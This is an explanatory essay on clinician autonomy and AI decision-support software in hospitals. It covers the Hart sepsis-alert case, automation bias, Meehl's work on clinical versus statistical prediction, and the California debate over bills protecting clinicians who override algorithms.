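# Clinician autonomy and AI decision support: efficiency targets, default pathways, radiology and intensive care

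## How a software output becomes a clinical order

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a prediction, flag or recommendation about a patient's diagnosis, treatment or timing of care. Simple systems check a new prescription against a patient's allergies. Others use machine learning to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate, or to mark a suspicious area on a scan. According to ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, 71% of hospitals in a 2024 national survey used predictive AI within their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier. Hospitals generally describe the software as support and say that the clinician makes the decision. Nurses' unions in particular doubt that this happens in practice, and a case from a Nevada emergency department shows why.

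### The Hart case

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts a case from some years ago, when Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, was helping out in the emergency department. An ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection for which early treatment is critical. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required.

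Hart examined the patient and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the routine large infusion of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The Associated Press report *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025) gives a different ending, in which the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened. Perrone also wrote that Hart "raised his concern" and did not mention a refusal. The difference in treatment matters a little, because a slow infusion keeps the protocol's treatment and changes the rate, while dopamine replaces the treatment. In both versions, Hart's objection changed the patient's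 care only after a physician took it up.

The evidence for this is thin. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) is a shorter version of the Associated Press text. *AI enters the exam room* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, reproduces the magazine article under a title hedged with "purportedly" and "reportedly". The story seems to rest mainly on Hart's recollection. The hospital declined to comment on a specific case, and neither account reports how the patient fared or whether she had sepsis. She may well have had it. As far as the accounts show, Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the flag, not to the flag itself.

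### Who controls each step

Five steps lay between the software and the patient's vein, and different people controlled them.

| Step | In the Hart case | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Output: the software calculates a risk or detects a finding | A result indicating possible sepsis | The vendor, or the hospital's own developers |
| Alert: the output appears on someone's screen | The sepsis flag | The hospital, within the settings that the vendor offers |
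| Protocol: a standing rule attaches a response to the alert | A large dose of fluids at once | The hospital's clinical leadership |
| Order: someone with authority directs the treatment of this patient | The charge nurse's instruction, later the physician's order | A physician, or a supervisor applying the protocol |
| Action: someone gives or withholds the treatment | Hart at the bedside | The bedside clinician |

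The hospital and its suppliers settle the first three steps before any patient arrives. ONC found that 80% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had models from their health records vendor, 52% had models from other companies and 50% had built some themselves. Asked who was accountable for evaluating the models, two-thirds of these hospitals named a special AI committee or task force, 60% named department leaders, 56% a decision support committee and 55% a designated senior executive. Clinicians sit on many of these committees, but the survey had no category for the nurses and physicians who receive the alerts.

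A protocol creates a default pathway, the course of care that goes ahead unless someone acts to change it. In sepsis care, this is often a sepsis bundle, a fixed set of tests and treatments that staff must give within a set time once they suspect the disease. Once the flag appeared, this woman would receive fluids unless someone decided to withhold them, whereas before, someone had to decide to give them. Software can reinforce the pathway with a hard stop, which blocks the user from continuing, or a soft stop, which the user can pass by acknowledging it or giving a reason. Even without either, people tend to favour a preset option.

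A single product can cover several of the steps. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, notes that people use the term for alerts, clinical guidelines and ready-made sets of orders. It separates software that informs a professional's judgment from software meant to "replace or direct" it. Hart's case does not fit this division well, because in both accounts the software only raised a flag, and the direction came from the protocol and the charge nurse. Someone inspecting only the software could have classed it as advisory, even though its output was in effect an instruction to the nurse at the bedside.

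### Trusting the software too much or too little

A clinician overrides a system when they reject something it flagged or act on something it did not flag. Clinicians can override too seldom or too often.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because no prompt appeared. Urgency makes the bias worse because it leaves no time to weigh other information. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a wider change in clinical work "from decision-maker to AI reviewer" and doubts that people review consistently. When a model rarely errs, clinicians grow less vigilant and miss the few errors it makes. The agency also notes the irony that hospitals often adopt these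 tools to reduce mental load, yet clinicians may get that relief by checking less carefully. Efficiency targets are goals for volume, speed, length of stay or cost against which a hospital measures staff or departments. A hospital that builds the expected saving into such a target may be relying on clinicians to skip some of the checking.

The opposite fault is unwarranted distrust of algorithms. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, written to train British health staff, describes two forms. In aversion bias, a clinician distrusts a system despite strong evidence that it performs well. In rejection bias, a clinician dismisses an output because it contradicts intuition, without asking whether the software has detected something real. Alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts after too many false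 ones, can have the same result. Attitudes seem to polarise in fast-paced settings such as emergency triage, where clinicians have little chance to examine any one output.

Hart's refusal does not look like either form of distrust, because he could point to a catheter. The charge nurse's reason for telling him to go ahead is less clear. It may have been trust in the alert, obedience to the protocol, or a reasonable fear of delaying treatment for a woman with very low blood pressure. This ambiguity affects the agreement rate, a common measure of how clinicians use such systems. The rate is the share of cases in which the clinician's decision matches the system's output. If Hart had given the fluids against his own judgment, the case would have counted as agreement.

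### What researchers mean by clinician autonomy

Clinician autonomy is a clinician's freedom to decide on a patient's care using professional judgment, within the standard of care and the scope of their licence. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. In *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Düvel and colleagues (2025) searched for qualitative research published before November 2023 and found 369 papers, of which only seven qualified. They sorted the results using a 1986 model that divides physician autonomy into seven components, some clinical and some economic. The studies covered five of these components, within which the reviewers identified 11 narrower aspects. None addressed control over earnings or the acceptance of patients.

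| Component | Aspect | Studies | What they reported about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of specialty and location | Replacement of physicians | 3 | Mixed to negative |
| | Replacement of whole specialties | 3 | Mixed to negative |
| Nature and volume of tasks | Workflow and efficiency | 7 | Conflicting |
| | Customising the tools | 2 | Benefits only |
| | Physicians' part in design | 2 | Agreement that they should have one |
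| Diagnosis and treatment | Clinical decision-making | 7 | Conflicting |
| | Expertise and skills | 7 | Conflicting |
| Evaluation of care | Legal consequences | 6 | Harms only |
| | Patients' judgments of care | 5 | Conflicting |
| Control over other professionals | Status and prestige | 2 | Conflicting |
| | Direct authority | 2 | Conflicting |

Five studies reported fears that AI would erode physicians' freedom to make clinical decisions. Four reported that it might strengthen that freedom, especially for less experienced doctors, by confirming their decisions, suggesting options or helping them keep to guidelines. Grosser and colleagues point out that helping doctors keep to guidelines could instead count as a loss of autonomy, because in the 1986 model the enforcement of clinical protocols limits a physician's control. Which it is depends on whether one judges autonomy by the quality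 of a physician's decisions or by the physician's freedom to make them.

Participants in all seven studies expected AI to save time, but some in three of them also expected to lose time entering data, fixing errors and training. Legal consequences were the only topic on which views were uniformly negative. Physicians feared that they would be liable if they disagreed with a system and that hospitals would later use the software to audit their decisions.

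These are mostly opinions about hypothetical systems. Six of the seven studies did not set out to recruit people who had used medical AI, and most showed participants written scenarios or videos. Some of the same researchers have since interviewed seven physicians at two German hospitals, including intensive care specialists, who had used a system that recommends antibiotics for sepsis (Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*). Most expected no loss of clinical autonomy, and all thought the physician should remain the decision-maker. Some nonetheless expected that savings achieved with AI would lead to cost pressure on doctors, and one imagined health insurers pressing physicians to listen to the software. A few said that disagreement with the system would make them doubt themselves, while others said it would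 not.

Seven interviews with a median length of 21 minutes are limited evidence, and the researchers were mainly testing their questionnaire. Still, the answers suggest that physicians can feel secure in their right to decide but uneasy about the conditions in which they decide. Both projects also centre on physicians, who hold more authority than Hart did.

### What an override requires

A policy may permit clinicians to override the software, but to decline its recommendation in practice they also need information, time, authority and protection from penalty.

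The information concerns both the patient and the basis of the output. Hart had seen the catheter, but neither account reports whether he could also see what had triggered the flag. Clinicians often have information that the software lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models work mostly from electronic records and miss how a patient walks or answers questions. Clinicians may know much less about the software. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Health in California, described a chest-worn sensor whose alerts reported changes in vital signs without specifics, which left her little to agree or disagree with. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. To let clinicians review a recommendation independently, the FDA recommends that developers disclose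 the inputs, how they built and tested the algorithm, the patients whose data they used, and anything missing or unexpected in the current patient's data.

Such disclosure helps only clinicians who have time to read it. The FDA acknowledges in its guidance that in critical, time-sensitive decisions, a professional "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency therefore continues to oversee software for such decisions as a medical device, which may improve the product but does not give the clinician more time. Hart needed little time because his reason for objecting was visible on the patient's chest. If his objection had depended on old records or a pending blood test, it would have come too late, or he would have had to delay treatment while he checked.

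Hart could refuse to start the infusion himself, but he lacked the authority to prescribe dopamine or suspend the protocol. The charge nurse could presumably have asked a colleague to start the fluids. The physician had the authority to change the order, but did so only because the argument took place within earshot.

Neither account reports that the hospital disciplined Hart or mentions a rule that would have protected him. Scientific American says his objection came across at the time "as defiance". National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, has helped organise more than 20 demonstrations, according to Perrone, to demand a say in how hospitals use AI and protection from discipline when nurses disregard automated advice. Hart had the information, just enough time and part of the authority, but no reported protection.

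### A radiologist's shift and an intensive care unit

A radiologist spends most of a shift working through a worklist, the queue of scans waiting to be read. For each scan, the radiologist reads the referring doctor's question, looks through the images, compares them with earlier ones and dictates a report, often interrupted by calls from the wards. Software can reorder the worklist so that a suspected brain bleed comes first, or mark possible findings on the image. No one orders the radiologist to accept a mark, but rejecting one takes time, because it means looking again and perhaps explaining why while the queue grows. Staff interviewed for Health Education England stressed that a human expert still reads every image when software sets the order, but warned that readers under pressure may come to treat the absence of a flag as a sign of low risk. In some departments, an on-call radiologist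 issues an urgent first report, and a specialist may later review it and add a correction, with the original kept on file.

An intensive care unit treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. A nurse typically looks after one or two of them, monitoring them and adjusting ventilators and drug infusions within limits set by a physician. Physicians review each patient on daily rounds and return when something changes, so treatment proceeds in small steps that the team can revise within hours. Software predictions and recommendations arrive among many alarms and test results, and a nurse who disagrees with one usually has to persuade somebody else. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse who also serves on the rapid-response team of a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that by his estimate roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are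 false. His estimate does not measure the accuracy of sepsis models in general, which is disputed. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which draws nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with the care teams. Both statements can be true, because a nurse may be free to reject what an alert suggests but still have to evaluate it.

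Supporters of having clinicians follow the recommended pathway by default argue that it brings sound treatment to patients faster and more consistently than individual judgment does, and that permission to override it is enough of a safeguard for exceptional cases. Others want clinicians to have a protected right to decline, arguing that permission to override offers little protection where workload, targets and the risk of discipline make it difficult or risky to use.

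## The case for following the recommended pathway by default

Supporters of default pathways generally accept that a clinician may depart from one for a good reason, but they want the hospital to be able to examine that reason afterwards. A coalition of hospitals, physicians' organisations, health plans and technology companies argued much of their case in 2026, when it opposed California's AB 2575, a bill to protect health workers who override decision support systems. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

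The case rests on four claims. Care varies between clinicians for reasons unrelated to their patients. Statistical rules often predict at least as well as clinicians do. Demand exceeds what staff can meet, so delays also harm patients. Finally, a hospital responsible for safety must be able to correct a clinician's mistaken override. Evidence could in principle settle the first three claims. The fourth is mainly about who should hold authority, though it includes a prediction about how hospitals would behave if the law protected overrides.

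### Variation between clinicians

Quality-improvement specialists call a difference in care unwarranted when patients' illnesses, their preferences and the medical evidence do not explain it. The American physician John Wennberg, who made the idea prominent, reported with Alan Gittelsohn in 1973 that the rate of tonsil removal in some parts of Vermont was more than ten times the rate in others. Differences that large suggest that some patients have unnecessary operations, that others miss treatment they need, or both. The equivalent in sepsis care is when the timing of a patient's antibiotics depends on who is on shift. A default pathway is meant to reduce such differences.

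Clinicians can differ even when they have the same information. In a study described in the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, three skilled judges read the same interview material and predicted which clients would make progress (extracted by Rufus Pollock in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). The judges disagreed with one another, and none predicted better than chance. They rated more specific factors reliably but could not combine them into a useful prediction. A crude formula that combined those ratings did predict progress, including in a fresh sample of 47 cases.

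Uniform care may expose every patient to the same mistake. The California Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, describes a system introduced in 2007 to estimate whether women who had previously had a caesarean could safely give birth vaginally. A 2017 study found that it predicted lower chances of success for Black and Latino women than for similar white women, and according to the analysis, doctors performed more caesareans on them as a result. Doctors working without the system would also have made errors, but those errors might not all have steered the same groups of women towards surgery. Supporters can reply that a shared error is easier to find and correct than many individual ones, although finding this one took ten years.

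Some variation is also warranted. A hospital that gives less fluid to sepsis patients with kidney disease than to its other sepsis patients may be treating both groups well. Before managers count a departure from the pathway as a fault, they need to know how much of the variation reflects differences between patients, and the records they use may not include the fact that explains the clinician's decision.

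### Meehl's comparison and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl asked whether a clinician or a statistical rule is right more often when both have the same information about a person and must choose among a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. The clinician combines the information by judgment, and the rule combines it according to how often each outcome followed in past cases.

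Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one counted. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. Two of the studies in Pollock's extracts tested rules that used only two variables. In one, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 university freshmen from their school rank and one aptitude score. Experienced counsellors had the same two figures, several more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student, and did no better. In the other, 14 counsellors made predictions for 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than the two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly.

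In the second study, when counsellors knew the equation's prediction and adjusted it, the result tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, although this finding was of borderline significance. Counsellors who were weak predictors did as well as strong ones when they had the statistical table. For a manager, these findings are nearly the whole argument for a default: it improves the weakest decisions, and discretionary changes may make the rest slightly worse.

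Later research broadly supports Meehl. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, summarises two meta-analyses. The first, published in 2000, covered 136 predictions. Mechanical methods were better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, performance was roughly equal in 48%, and clinicians were substantially better in under 6%. The second, from 2006, covered 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better in 52% of them, performance was similar in 38%, and clinicians did better in 10%.

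Meehl accepted that a clinician may know a decisive fact that the rule does not take into account. In his example, an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that a Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should abandon the table. But clinicians can also believe a case is exceptional when it is not. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they insist that a case is different. If they do worse than the table in those cases, he wrote, "we would be well advised to ignore" them.

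An invented example shows why the counting matters. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 20 of them will deteriorate. A forecaster gives each patient a probability of deteriorating, and the penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 if not. Someone who knows only the records does best by forecasting 20% for everyone, which gives an average penalty of 0.16. Now suppose a clinician forecasts 0% for half of the patients and 40% for the rest. If these hunches are unrelated to the outcome, so that ten patients in each half deteriorate, the average penalty rises to 0.20. If the clinician has noticed something real, and all 20 deteriorations occur in the second half, it falls to 0.12. The forecasts are the same in both cases, and nobody could tell from a single patient whether the clinician had noticed something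 real.

The dialysis catheter in Hart's case seems to be a "broken-leg" exception. A supporter of default pathways can accept that Hart was right to object and still ask how often nurses who object for such reasons are right, a question covered in a later section. They could also argue that kidney failure is common enough for the hospital to account for it in the protocol, so that the next nurse would not need to refuse.

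Recht accepts Meehl's result but argues that it follows almost by definition. If predictions are scored by their average success, the best method must be the one that uses past averages well. Recht adds that the effect on an individual matters more to that person than the effect on the average. This is a fair point about values, but it does not justify a clinician in making exceptions that are usually wrong, because those exceptions also harm individual patients.

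A more practical objection is that Meehl compared clinicians with well-made rules on narrow questions, whereas a hospital buys a particular product. According to Recht, statistical rules quickly lose accuracy as populations change, yet medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades. A rule that predicts accurately can also make bad recommendations. The California Assembly analysis describes a model, trained on 15,000 pneumonia patients, that recommended sending asthmatics home because they died less often than other patients. They died less often because hospitals gave them more intensive care. The same analysis reports a 2023 experiment in which clinicians diagnosed lung and heart conditions from X-rays. They were right 73% of the time unaided, 76–78% with a good model, and only 62% with a systematically biased one. Meehl's findings therefore support following a rule that the hospital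 has tested on its own patients and keeps up to date. The experiment also suggests that letting clinicians override a model may not be a sufficient safeguard, since they were free to reject the biased model's advice and often failed to do so.

Meehl's comparison also does not cover everything in a pathway. He had in mind questions like whether a patient has sepsis. Deciding how to treat a septic patient whose kidneys have failed is more open-ended, and Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

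### Too few staff and too many scans

A radiologist who spends ten minutes confirming a correct flag delays every patient further down the worklist, and those patients are not there to object. Supporters of defaults say that debates about autonomy tend to overlook the delays caused by extra checking.

The shortage is easiest to see in imaging. In *Rising Imaging Volume in Radiology*, Hall (2026) interviewed three radiologists about a study of US Medicare patients. The study found that the time taken to report a scan rose by 110% between 2014 and 2023, with 87% of the increase coming in the last two years. David Larson of Stanford said that the number of scans was growing faster than radiologists' capacity to read them, and that colleagues faced stacks of scans that were days or even weeks old. He said departments had first expected radiologists to work harder, but had reached the limits of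 that approach.

Delay causes harm much faster in emergencies. In a March letter to the Assembly's health committee, the coalition wrote that a stroke destroys about 1.9 million neurons for each minute without treatment (California Hospital Association, *AB 2575 (Ortega)*, 2026). It pointed to software that finds blocked arteries on brain scans and alerts the stroke team within minutes. It also said that sepsis kills more than 350,000 Americans a year and that early alerts directly reduce deaths, but it didn't say by how much. A second letter, sent to the Senate's health committee in June, described AI as a "force multiplier" that lets the same number of clinicians do more (California Hospital Association, *AB 2575 (Ortega)*, 2026). It cited an economic analysis estimating that wider use of AI could save 5–10% of US health spending, or $200–360 billion a year.

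These figures make a good case for faster care but a weaker one for accepting recommendations by default. Nicholas Galante, another radiologist Hall interviewed, said that AI was having its most immediate effect in tasks other than interpreting images, such as writing reports. Andrew Del Gaizo, who works for Rad AI and has an interest in the technology's success, warned that poorly integrated tools could make things worse by adding clicks. A radiologist can use AI to dictate faster without accepting any recommendation from it. Stroke software can likewise save minutes by alerting the team sooner, while a physician still reads the scan. To show that a default saves time, a hospital would have to measure the whole process, including the time staff spend on false alerts. The economic analysis projected savings from AI across the health system but did not separately estimate what hospitals would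 gain if clinicians declined recommendations less often.

### The hospital's power to correct an override

If a clinician overrides a system and the patient is harmed, the hospital will have to answer to the family, the regulator and perhaps a court. Managers argue that they cannot take this responsibility without the power to review the decision and, where necessary, to retrain or discipline the person who made it. Meehl's reasoning supports at least the power to review, because nobody can learn whether a clinician's overrides are sound unless someone records them and how they turn out.

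The coalition pressed this point in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to state senators on 18 August. It said the bill would give health workers "unrestrained authority to override" a system's output without review or supervision, and would let them decide subjectively whether to use potentially life-saving data. It also said hospitals would face liability if they addressed a clinician's error through discipline or peer review, in which colleagues examine the care. In the June letter, the California Hospital Association and its allies had said hospitals could not take corrective action whether the override had harmed the patient or the harm had been averted.

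The word "unrestrained" is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. In April, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had amended the bill so that it barred retaliation "based solely" on a worker overriding or relying on a system's output. The amended version did not change the worker's duty to meet the standard of care and stay within the scope of practice. The hospital association's spokesman told Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* that a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". The bill's author, Liz Ortega, replied that clinicians would still have to follow the standard of care. She also planned an amendment to clarify that employers could discipline workers for other reasons.

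The amendments did not remove a narrower form of the coalition's worry. If a hospital disciplined a nurse after a harmful override, somebody would have to decide whether it was punishing poor care, as the hospital would say, or the override itself, as the nurse would say. The bill allowed workers to take such complaints to the state's Labor Commissioner, and according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the governor vetoed it because that office lacked the expertise to judge clinical standards. Sending the complaints to a different body might meet that objection. The coalition also predicted that hospitals would withdraw useful tools if the bill passed, but the letters offer no example of a hospital that did so under a similar law.

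The hospital association took a different view of institutional responsibility when it opposed AB 1979, a companion bill that the governor signed. An earlier version would have required hospitals to ensure that clinicians exercised independent judgment. In *AB 1979 (Bonta) — Oppose Unless Amended*, Farouk (2026) objected for the association that this would make the hospital responsible for something "only the individual practitioner can actually do or fail to do". The two positions are compatible, since a hospital can review a decision afterwards without being able to guarantee it in advance. Together, however, they would leave the hospital with power over the clinician's judgment but no legal duty to ensure that the clinician could exercise it.

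Much of the coalition's case concerned paperwork and had little to do with overrides. It objected to the information that hospitals would have to give staff about each system, and argued that the fixed cost of compliance would fall hardest on hospitals serving poor patients. The University of California estimated its own cost at about $30 million a year, according to the California Assembly analysis. A legislature could reduce these costs and still protect clinicians who decline a recommendation. Ortega made some concessions of this kind at a Senate hearing recorded by CalMatters, accepting amendments that addressed the length of the disclosures and dropped a requirement for 90 days' notice.

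Clinicians were divided. The California Nurses Association co-sponsored AB 2575, while the California Medical Association and the state's societies of radiologists and pathologists opposed it. The nurses also sponsored AB 1979, and the physicians again objected. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) quotes the medical association's warning that the bill would in effect prohibit useful tools even under a physician's direct supervision. Physicians have more authority than nurses to change an order, which probably explains part of the disagreement. In its June letter, the California Hospital Association coalition, which included the medical association, complained that AB 2575 would undermine physicians' judgment and move hospitals away from "physician-led care".

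## The case for a protected right to decline

A protected right to decline would mean that clinicians could not be punished for overriding the software, though they could still be punished for poor care. One argument for it is that clinicians notice things at the bedside that software does not detect. Another is that clinicians answer for the decision, so they must be able to make it, and permission to override gives them little control if they are penalized for using it. Finally, clinicians who seldom exercise judgment may lose it, and then nobody could catch the software's mistakes.

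The nurses' version appears in the California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026), a fact sheet for the bill, which the union co-sponsored. The association is affiliated with National Nurses United, which has about 225,000 members, according to Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024). Unions defend jobs as well as patients, and both concerns appear in the AI provisions that HFMA, an association for healthcare finance managers, lists from nurses' contracts and labour disputes. One protects nurses' clinical judgment, while others require hospitals to discuss the loss of union jobs or forbid them to replace certain nurses with AI.

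### Privilege or protection

Those provisions need different justifications. A profession may value autonomy as a privilege that brings status and freedom from supervision. Patients have little reason to care about that, but they do have reason to care whether their clinician can depart from a rule that does not suit their case.

Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, defend physicians' autonomy only as a protection for patients. Patients may choose arbitrarily because their lives are their own, but physicians may not. Physicians need discretion because general rules cannot cover every patient's circumstances and wishes, and that discretion is legitimate only as long as it serves patients better than the alternatives. If physicians demonstrably make better decisions for patients with a tool than without it, they have no right to ignore it. They may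 still decline a particular recommendation, and sometimes must, when they have arguments that it is wrong for the individual patient.

To exercise this discretion, a physician needs information about the tool and its output, and the competence to weigh that output against other knowledge and explain it to the patient. The choice must also be voluntary, which means that the institution lets physicians deviate in justified cases without negative consequences. Even without a formal order to comply, the choice may not be voluntary if, for instance, a department is so short of staff that nobody has time to review the output.

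Funer and Wiesing, medical ethicists at the University of Tübingen, received foundation funding for their work and declare no commercial interest. Their essay is conceptual and offers no data on how physicians use their discretion. They also set aside the fair distribution of scarce resources because they assume medicine must first serve the individual patient, so they say little about patients waiting further down the worklist. They write only about physicians, but their reasoning seems to apply to nurses too, since it depends on what patients gain rather than on the clinician's rank.

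### What the record lacks

A National Nurses United post, quoted in 404 Media's *Nurses Protest 'Deeply Troubling' Use of AI in Hospitals*, named skin tone, demeanour and the smell of the breath as signs of a patient's condition. Aretha Morgan, a paediatric emergency nurse and union board member quoted by Advisory Board (2024), also described assessment as touching, hearing, seeing and smelling. The catheter that Adam Hart noticed was evidence of this kind.

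Funer and Wiesing argue more generally that training data contain only what somebody was able to measure, so the software cannot take anything else about a patient into account. What the patient wants may be among the things left out. Suppose a model correctly predicts that an elderly man would live longer on a ventilator, but he has just told his nurse that he does not want one. The prediction does not settle how he should be treated, and if the hospital makes the recommendation to ventilate him hard to decline, both he and the nurse have less control over his treatment.

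Having more information does not guarantee a better decision, as Meehl's counsellors showed. The premise that clinicians have information the software lacks also fits some jobs better than others. A radiologist reading scans from another building doesn't meet the patient and sees much the same image as the software. As hospitals add sensors, some of what nurses now notice may enter the record. A patient's wishes are harder to capture because they can change during a conversation.

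### Responsibility and control

Blaming people for what they could not control is unfair to them and dangerous for patients, because it leaves the cause of the harm in place. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to medicine in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*. They start from the claim that software cannot be a moral agent, because it does not understand moral norms, act consciously or assume responsibility. Responsibility therefore stays with the clinician, who must have real authority over the software's output. They argue that this requires, among other things, a "prohibition of forced automation".

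The conclusion does not quite follow. Even if software cannot be responsible, other people can be, including the managers who wrote the protocol and the developers who built the model. A hospital could match responsibility with control by giving the nurse more control, or by removing both the decision and the blame from the nurse. The principle rules out only blaming the nurse for the hospital's decision. To show that the nurse should have control, its defenders also need the first premise, that the nurse knows something the hospital's rule does not take into account.

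*Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 essay by Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compares some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a system they had limited control over fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. They made mistakes and received much of the blame, although the design of the control room had helped to mislead them.

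If a nurse follows a mistaken alert and the patient is harmed, the hospital can blame the nurse for not catching the error. It can also blame a nurse who overrides a correct alert for ignoring a warning. In both cases, the people who chose the software and set its thresholds may escape scrutiny. This is an analogy from nuclear power and aviation, and it does not establish how often hospitals behave this way.

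The California Nurses Association similarly objects to developers and hospitals trying to shift liability to "a human health care worker in the loop". AB 2575 would have protected overrides and stopped developers and hospitals from using a clinician's presence alone as a defence against liability. The second provision would help even nurses who never override anything.

### When using the permission brings a penalty

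A nurse who is almost certain that an alert is wrong still takes little personal risk by following it, because the protocol calls for it. A nurse who declines it gets no reward for being right and may be disciplined for being wrong. Someone who thought only of their own position would therefore follow the alert every time, whatever they believed about the patient, even if the hospital had never forbidden overrides.

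Funer and Wiesing warn that, without solid legal safeguards, recommendations may become "quasi-commands" because physicians fear the legal consequences of departing from them. They add that a person who disagrees with software often has to produce more and better evidence than the recommendation was based on. The California Nurses Association lists discipline, performance penalties and consequences for workload among the things clinicians may fear. Its fact sheet includes no examples of a hospital punishing someone for an override and no estimate of how often this happens. Fear may still change behaviour, since a nurse who complies gives the employer nothing to punish, but without documented cases the size of the problem is unknown.

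Some evidence comes from a survey of 2,300 nurses that National Nurses United ran in early 2024. Advisory Board reported that where automated systems predicted outcomes, complications and discharge needs, 40% of nurses said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgment. This does not mean they had to act on the scores. The union was also not a neutral investigator. It said the results showed that the technology undermines patient safety, and it published them with a call for an "immediate pause" on AI in healthcare.

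Clinicians can also be penalised for the time they take to check a recommendation. Seven current and former Kaiser Permanente advice nurses said managers routinely criticised colleagues who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, according to KVIA's *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), a republished investigation by The Markup. The nurses described criticism for long calls, not for rejecting AI advice, but a nurse who doubted a recommendation would probably need a longer call.

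*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) examines the systems that shape the rest of a nurse's shift. It opens with Susan, a fictional composite of real nurses, who had asked not to work a shift but has to work it because she can't find anyone able to override the scheduling software. She then spends part of the night correcting AI-written summaries and orders. Wells and Park compiled an inventory of such tools from focus groups and from industry and news sources, then refined it in a workshop. They studied three in depth: Timpani, a scheduling system; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and charting software from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records.

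Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states, and a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of their report. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United. Nurses said that the scheduling tool Timpani had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit severely short of staff. A month earlier, *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) had reported similar complaints from several locations. Wells and Park also found that hospitals often failed to tell nurses what had changed, and that nurses had no guidance about who was responsible when a tool made an error.

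Wells and Park acknowledge that their sample is too small to show how common these experiences are. HCA, the hospital company that uses Timpani at more than 130 hospitals, replied that the opinions of 16 union members could not measure the software's performance, and that Timpani had saved nurse managers a great deal of time. Wells and Park's publisher, the AI Now Institute, is openly critical of the industry. Its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* describes the institute's work with healthcare unions and suggests that the future of healthcare may depend on rejecting AI companies' vision of it.

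This evidence concerns schedules rather than clinical recommendations, so it bears only indirectly on the right to decline a recommendation. But when a schedule leaves a unit short of nurses, they also lack the time to question an alert, and protection from discipline would not fix that. Wells and Park dispute that there are too few nurses to hire, and blame hospitals that cut staffing to save money. If they are right, the coalition's case for AI as a "force multiplier" is weaker for nursing, because hospitals' own staffing choices cause some of the pressure that leaves nurses too little time to check alerts. Their argument does not address the shortage of radiologists.

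### Judgment that goes unused

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Automation had left them with the hardest part of the job and little practice in flying by hand at high altitude. Critics fear that hospitals will put clinicians in the same position, where they would have to recognise the software's rare errors after years of accepting its usually correct output.

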